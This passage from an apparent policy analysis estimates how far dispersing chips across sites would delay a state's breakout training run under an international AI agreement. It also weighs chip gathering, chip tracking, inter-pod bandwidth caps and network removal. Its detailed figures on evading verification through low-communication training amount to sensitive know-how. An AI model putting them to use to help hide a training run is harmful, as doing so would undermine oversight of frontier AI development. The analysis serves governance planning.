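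China has much less computing power than the United States, and its sites are smaller. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. At 40% utilisation, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site would take 357 days to perform 10^27 FLOP but only 36 days to perform 10^26. So the first premise holds for China if the target is the largest models, but not if it is a typical Claude model.

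### What ten sites would have to exchange

Suppose a state has 500,000 H100-equivalents, spread evenly over ten sites that form a ring of 5,000 kilometres. The total is set at a little over a quarter of mainland China's stock to allow for chips that are broken, too isolated or needed for other work.

With 10^27 FLOP, the state could train a dense model of 3 trillion parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's rule gives a critical batch size of about 183 million tokens. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, each step takes 16.5 seconds of computing. If the sites exchange gradients at every step, each link has to carry about 43 terabits in each direction.

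| Capacity of each link | Sites exchange data | Efficiency factor | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | every step | 0.04 | 1,570 days |
| 3.2 Tbit/s | every step | 0.55 | 105 days |
| 6.4 Tbit/s | every step | 0.71 | 82 days |
| 51.2 Tbit/s | every step | 0.95 | 61 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | every 100 steps | 0.65–0.9 | 64–89 days |

The first four rows count only the time chips spend waiting, and assume that chips can't compute while they exchange data. In the last row, the chips hardly wait, and the range mostly reflects how much less the model learns when ten copies train separately between exchanges.

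The second premise is the weakest. The pieces of one model copy must exchange data constantly, but engineers can keep those pieces within a site. Kryś and colleagues report that low-communication methods often cut synchronisation between sites by as much as a factor of 500. With these methods, training time on the same 100 Gbit/s links falls from more than four years (first row) to between two and three months (last row).

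The third premise holds for some links and training methods but not others. Epoch AI's conclusion that 10 Gbit/s business internet connections are nowhere near enough is right for synchronous training. It calculates that such a connection could send the gradient of only a 560-million-parameter model in under a second. But if the ten sites exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps and spread the traffic evenly, each link would need only about 6.5 Gbit/s. The main problem with a 10 Gbit/s connection would then be slow recovery from failures, because copying the model and its optimiser's averages to a restarted site would take at least eight hours.

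Large data centres usually have more capacity than that, or could get it from a carrier within days. The third premise therefore fails for low-communication training between large sites. It may well hold for synchronous training in China, because the number of spare fibre strands at each site is not public.

The fourth premise fits a company that places an order in late 2026 better than a government that can take equipment from its own carriers. One full fibre pair around the ten-site ring would need 1,280 coherent modules, while the example national backbone given earlier contained at least 8,000. The ring would also need about 125 amplifiers if they were not already in place, or 250 with a separate one for each wavelength band. A state would have more trouble finding the amplifiers than the modules, but both numbers are small for a country with a large telecoms industry.

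### How long the run takes

The 500,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. In a single cluster, the run would take

10^27 ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

| Arrangement | Efficiency factor | Training time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1 | 58 days | none |
| Ten sites, small loss | 0.95 | 61 days | 3 days |
| Ten sites, moderate loss | 0.8 | 72 days | 14 days |
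| Ten sites, heavy loss | 0.5 | 116 days | 58 days |
| One site with 50,000 chips, working alone | – | 579 days | 521 days |

Even an inefficient pool is much faster than one site. Pooling ten equal sites is faster than using one as long as the efficiency factor is above 0.1, and for M equal sites the threshold is 1/M. Scattering would protect an agreement in the way the four premises imply only if nearly all the added computing power were wasted. No published test of low-communication training has shown a loss close to that large.

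A state would probably not carry out the 579-day run. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018. Longer runs have diminishing returns, though, because a team that starts later can use better methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a state with one 50,000-chip site would do best to wait six months and then train for 11 months, which would give it a model after 517 days instead of 579. The advantage of waiting would shrink or disappear if an agreement slowed research on algorithms.

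For the smaller target of 10^26 FLOP, all these training times fall by a factor of ten. One 50,000-chip site could finish alone in 58 days, and the ten sites together would need about a week at an efficiency factor of 0.8. A state that failed to link its sites would lose at most 52 days compared with one big cluster.

### Adding the time to set up links

The state may also lose time before training starts. The table below combines the slowdown with three possible starting points for the ten-site run. The set-up times come from the earlier estimates for fibre and equipment, and exclude work that a single cluster would also need.

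| State of the links | Extra set-up time | Efficiency factor | Dispersal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing links suffice | 0–2 weeks | 0.65–0.9 | 6–45 days |
| State lights dark fibre first | 1–3 months | 0.9–0.95 | 33–96 days |
| State orders new equipment first | 12–15 months | 0.9–0.95 | 12–15 months |

The first row assumes low-communication training and the other two assume synchronous training. A state would rarely choose the third option, waiting a year for better links, because it would finish sooner by starting at once even if its existing links allowed an efficiency factor of just 0.14.

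Waiting for dark fibre is also usually a poor choice. If lighting the fibre takes 60 days and raises the efficiency factor to 0.95, the state would finish after 121 days. Waiting would therefore save time only if the state's existing links kept the factor below about 0.48.

The state could also train while crews work on the fibre. At a factor of 0.5, the run would complete the equivalent of 30 single-cluster days in the first 60 days. The remaining 28 would take 29 days at a factor of 0.95, so the run would finish after 89 days, compared with 116 if the state never improved the links and 121 if it waited for the upgrade before training. This assumes that engineers can switch from low-communication to synchronous training partway through without harming the model, which would be risky to try for the first time on a run of this size.

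The most likely delay for ten large sites is about three weeks: one week of extra set-up and two weeks lost to a slowdown factor of 0.8. The delay could plausibly range from one to six weeks. A serious training fault could push it beyond that range, but such faults also occur in single clusters, so only the additional faults caused by scattering count towards the delay.

### Hundreds of small sites

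If the same 500,000 chips were split across 300 sites of about 1,700 each, each site could still train its own copy of a 3-trillion-parameter model, which needs at least 600 H100s to hold it during training. If the chips were in rooms of 512, each copy would have to be split across two or more neighbouring rooms.

With the range of 0.25 to 0.65 estimated earlier for hundreds of sites, training would take 89 to 231 days, which is 31 to 174 days longer than in one cluster. Set-up would also take longer, because engineers would have to connect, test and maintain 300 sites instead of ten. If that adds two to eight weeks (a guess, since nobody has done it at this scale), dispersal would cause a total delay of six weeks to nearly eight months.

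*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds, through modeling, that efficiency falls steeply as sites become smaller and more numerous. Epoch AI limited its synchronous design to a couple of dozen sites and notes that more than 1,000 would need different ways to handle bandwidth, delays and switch costs.

A state with chips in both large and small sites could avoid the worst of these figures by training only at the large ones. Suppose half of the 500,000 chips are in five large sites and the rest are in small rooms. The five large sites, at a factor of 0.9, would finish in 129 days. Adding the small rooms would shorten the run only if the factor for the whole pool stayed above 0.45, which it might not.

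The small rooms would be more useful for generating rollouts and training data. If those tasks took half of the run's chip time and had an efficiency factor of 0.9, while pretraining had a factor of 0.4, the overall factor would be 0.55. All 500,000 chips would then finish the run in 105 days, compared with 145 days if the whole run had a factor of 0.4.

### Moving the chips instead

The state could avoid most of these losses by trucking its chips to one place. Transport itself would be easy. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 62,500 servers weigh roughly 8,000 tonnes, or about 800 ten-tonne truckloads.

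Handling the servers takes longer. If removing, packing, unpacking, installing and testing each one takes eight hours of work, the total is 500,000 hours, which would occupy 1,000 technicians for 50 ten-hour days, or 3,000 technicians for 17. Huawei's large systems would take more work because they contain about 23 optical modules for every H100-equivalent, and technicians would have to disconnect and clean many of them.

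The destination would also need about 19,500 switches and up to 3 million transceivers to join 500,000 chips at 400 Gbit/s each in one three-tier network. The state could bring most of these from the old sites, but it would still have to install and debug them as a single network five times as large as Colossus was when it opened. By comparison, linking the ten sites with one full fibre pair takes 1,280 modules.

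Electricity is the biggest obstacle. At 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 GPUs, the combined cluster would need 650 to 900 megawatts, and few places have that much to spare. Among the American gas plants that Epoch AI examined, the one with the most unused capacity had about 800 megawatts. Requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. A government could move its own project to the front of the queue, but it would still have to build substations and cooling systems. China has transmission lines that carry over 10 gigawatts, so it could bring in enough power, but it has no publicly known AI site large enough to use it.

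The move might take one to three months if a suitable hall with power and cooling already stood empty. It would take longer if the state had to build one, since xAI needed 122 days to build the first stage of Colossus, which held a fifth as many chips. Either way, moving would usually take longer than the roughly three weeks the state would lose by linking ten sites.

Moving the chips looks much better for small rooms. A room of 512 GPUs holds 64 servers, which fit on one truck and need less than a megawatt at the destination. Twenty technicians could do the handling in under three days. A state could fill whatever space its large sites had, and make more by switching off ordinary cloud servers. It could keep training on most of its chips while crews moved the rest a few rooms at a time.

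The number of chips a state could move from small rooms to large sites depends on how much spare power the large sites have. Running 250,000 relocated chips would take 325 to 450 megawatts. Chinese local governments have built computing centres ahead of demand, so some may have empty halls, but there seems to be no public figure for their spare power and cooling. Without that capacity, small rooms would still cause real delays.

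### Which input changes the answer most

The table varies one input at a time from the central case of ten sites, 500,000 chips, 10^27 FLOP, 40% utilisation, an efficiency factor of 0.8 and one week of extra set-up. The last column adds the extra set-up to the training time.

| Change | Dispersal delay | Set-up plus training |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 21 days | 79 days |
| No extra set-up | 14 days | 72 days |
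| 90 days of extra set-up | 104 days | 162 days |
| 15 months of extra set-up | 471 days | 528 days |
| Efficiency factor of 0.95 | 10 days | 68 days |
| Efficiency factor of 0.25 | 181 days | 238 days |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP | 8 days | 14 days |
| Run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 79 days | 369 days |
| 1.8 million chips | 11 days | 27 days |
| 250,000 chips | 36 days | 152 days |
| 30% utilisation | 26 days | 103 days |

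Set-up time could add the most to the dispersal delay, but only for a state that must wait for equipment before it can start. Low-communication training usually removes that need. The efficiency factor matters next most, and it depends mainly on whether the chips are in a few large sites or hundreds of small ones. For ten sites, values from 0.65 to 0.95 are plausible, and raising the factor from 0.65 to 0.95 saves only four weeks.

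The size of the run affects the total time far more than the network between ten sites does. A tenfold reduction in the target cuts the total from 79 days to 14. Better algorithms would have the same effect as a smaller target. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 are equivalent to about three times as much computation. A state that knew of an improvement that large could match a frontier model trained without it in about 31 days, less than half the time in the central case.

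There appears to be no published estimate of the dispersal delay. The closest is Epoch AI's design for 23 American sites, which adds at most five days to a 100-day run. The same proportional delay would add three days to a 58-day run, in line with the best synchronous case above. Both calculations use the same batch-size rule and the same kind of ring, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI also assumed purpose-built links and left out failures, so its figure is close to the smallest delay that scattering the chips could cause.

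A three-week delay is about 3% of two years, the lower end of the two to three years of breakout time that the LessWrong author wanted. It matters more in Gan's model, where an extra month of catch-up time keeps an agreement worthwhile for roughly four months longer. At that rate, three weeks would add almost three months.

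## Whether an agreement should gather chips or spread them out

Having its chips scattered across ten sites would delay a state by about three weeks, but an agreement could change where the chips are. It could require owners to gather their chips in a few declared sites, where inspectors could count and watch them, but a state that later seized those sites would have clusters ready for training. Requiring owners to keep the chips spread out would lengthen breakout time only by as much as the network slowed the state down, and it would give inspectors many more places to watch.

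### What each layout costs

The table compares four layouts for the example state, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents and wants to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP.

| Layout | Places to watch | Days from decision to trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 58 |
| Ten large sites | 10 | 79 |
| Five large sites and about 490 rooms of 512 chips | about 495 | 136 |
| 300 sites of about 1,700 chips | 300 | 103–287 |

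In the third row, the state trains only at its five large sites. If an agreement moved the chips from the small rooms into five more large sites, the state could finish 57 days sooner, but inspectors would have ten places to watch instead of about 495. Moving all the chips to one site would let the state finish another three weeks sooner and save inspectors very little work. Most of the benefit of gathering chips therefore comes from emptying the small rooms, and an agreement has little reason to go further.

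The number of sites matters because inspectors will be scarce. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, ten sites would need 20 inspectors and 495 sites would need 990, though a very large AI site would probably need more than two. The people best able to inspect an AI site are also the ones the industry most wants to hire. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

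Gathering chips also affects what other states can do in the time they have to respond. Scher and colleagues argue that gathered chips are easier to watch and, in a crisis, easier to strike, and that knowing this makes a state less likely to attempt a breakout. If they are right, having 79 days to respond with ten known sites could protect an agreement better than having 136 days with hundreds.

### The 2025 draft agreement

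Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose to gather. Their draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they meet any of three tests:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

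The 25 Gbit/s test is meant to separate data centres from everyone else. Hardly any home or office has a connection that fast, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. Few individuals own 16 H100s either, since 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft sets a low size limit because small clusters can still train models, though slowly. The table shows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP cap at 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision.

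| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easily authorities could find the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps with difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With difficulty |

A higher limit would make inspection easier but leave more useful clusters unwatched. Scher and colleagues describe the number as a best guess and say the agreement's technical body might have to lower it to eight.

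Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. The register would list every cluster's location, chips and network connections. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into larger facilities, though their owners could still use them remotely. The draft also bars countries from keeping chips in so many places that inspectors could not monitor them all.

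The 120 days may be too short if the receiving sites lack spare power and cooling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might have to build more data-centre capacity. They also suggest a staged version that would cover clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days.

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced that the definition now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The old definition already forbade training across many small clusters, because it covered any chips working together. But inspectors have to discover a violation before they can stop it, and clusters below the limits would not have to be registered. Memory determines how large a model a cluster can hold during training, so the new threshold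 reduces what each unregistered cluster could contribute.

MIRI expects the change to nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. More sites mean more purchases and more technicians who might report the operation. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller published experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain. The change has no effect on an open breakout, in which the state would use its declared sites.

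### Does scattered training undermine compute governance?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that training can be spread across many sites, partly because they have different violators in mind. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication Transformer that the fears are overstated. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, however many buildings the chips are in, and that governments can track those companies' purchases. They also think each site would still be too big to hide. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument.

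Kryś and colleagues are more worried. They expect low-communication training to make large runs harder to detect and, where volunteers pool their chips with nobody in charge, harder to shut down. The second concern applies less to a state's breakout, which would have someone in charge. They also stress that these methods change how developers can arrange their chips but do not reduce the number they need. Export controls on chips therefore remain useful, and Kryś and colleagues suggest extending them to the networking equipment inside servers.

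*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the most sceptical view, Mueller's, which is that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing and nobody could govern it without controlling computing infrastructure as a whole. The paper itself warns that governments could, within a decade, lose the ability to detect frontier runs if distributed training keeps scaling. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust.

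In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would focus on tracking chips rather than finding data centres, for three reasons. First, they doubt that inspectors can reliably find every site that matters. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Second, more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search would mostly turn up irrelevant data centres, some of them military. Third, fewer than 20 factories can make the chips, so it is practical to track each chip from production onwards. Rahman also recommends tracking chips, along with protection for whistleblowers, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

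Heim and Pilz consider companies that want to avoid regulation, while Scher and Thiergart consider a state willing to spend heavily on concealment. The second case matters more for an agreement between states, and it favours tracking chips. Tracking is weakest for chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, and factory records will not show where those chips are now.

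An agreement could eventually track chips where they are instead of gathering them. Scher and colleagues want chips in declared sites mainly because today's chips can't securely report their location and use. They expect secure reporting features to take two to five years to develop, and perhaps another one or two to add to existing chips.

Distributed training also has legitimate uses. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents it as a way for Europe to train frontier models on a small, fragmented stock of chips without having to power them all at one site. Inspectors therefore could not treat fast links between sites as proof of bad intent.

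### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors still need to know whether they are training new models or running existing ones. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site's chips into groups, called pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. The draft agreement would allow such restrictions.

The proposal assumes that training needs far more traffic between pods than inference does. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on pods of 128 H100s.

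1. In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod sends and receives a gradient of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second each way.
2. In inference, a pod takes in at most about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second.
3. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

Low-communication training weakens this assumption by greatly narrowing the gap. To account for the methods known in 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggest a much lower cap of about 1 megabit per second for each pod, intended to slow training roughly a hundredfold. This cap is only about 1.5 times what inference needs in their example, so inspectors could not lower it much further as training methods improve.

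Inference is also getting faster. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 recent GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, 11 times the 2024 cap. Better text compression would offset some of this. Even so, inspectors would have to keep revising the cap, and the margin between a level that permits inference and one that prevents training would shrink.

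Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a simple version of the system and tested it on two machines with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes. Generating images produced bursts of around 700 kilobytes per second, below the researchers' chosen limit of 1 megabyte. The monitor also detected a basic form of low-communication training.

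These results are encouraging, but they come from four GPUs and small models, far below the scale of a real data centre. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their software would need much stronger security before anyone could rely on it against a state. They also note that the assumption fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Caps have practical advantages, since engineers could install them in weeks and they reveal little about what users are doing. Caps would work best alongside cameras, inspectors and checks on declared work.

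A cap helps inspectors notice forbidden training, but it does little to delay a state that openly breaks the agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that operators can easily change networking equipment. This is convenient if the parties later agree to relax the rules, but it also means a government that withdraws can easily undo the restriction. If the cap is only a software setting, removing it might take hours.

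### Would removing network equipment buy time?

An agreement could go further and remove the equipment. Removing it only from the links between sites would achieve little, because the state could use its telecom carriers' networks, which the public needs and no agreement could dismantle. Spreading the chips across ten large sites would probably still cause a delay within the earlier range of one to six weeks.

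Removing the networks inside the sites would have a larger effect. The state would need about 19,500 switches and up to 3 million transceivers to reconnect its chips. If inspectors had sent the old equipment abroad, collecting replacements might take two weeks to three months. Three months is roughly how long China would need to divert that many transceivers from its exports. Installing and testing the networks would take another three weeks to four months.

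Together, these delays add between five weeks and seven months, which would raise the ten-site state's breakout time from 79 days to between four and ten months. If the equipment stayed in storage at the sites, the state would lose only the installation time.

The delay could well be in the lower part of that range. An agreement that permits inference has to leave the fast links within each pod in place, because large mixture-of-experts models need them, so the state would have fewer parts to replace. The state could also start training at the first sites it reconnects. The agreement could not ban the parts, since ordinary data centres use the same switches and transceivers.

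Even so, gathering the chips and removing the networking equipment looks better than leaving the chips scattered. In the example, moving the chips out of the small rooms shortens breakout time by 57 days, and removing the networks at the ten remaining sites lengthens it by between 35 and about 210 days. An agreement that did both would, at worst, shorten breakout time by about three weeks and, at best, lengthen it by five months. Inspectors would have ten sites to watch instead of about 495.

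None of these measures would extend breakout time to the two to three years that some advocates want. Destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them would, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would lose the use of existing AI, and they expect that inspectors can track the chips and check how owners use them.
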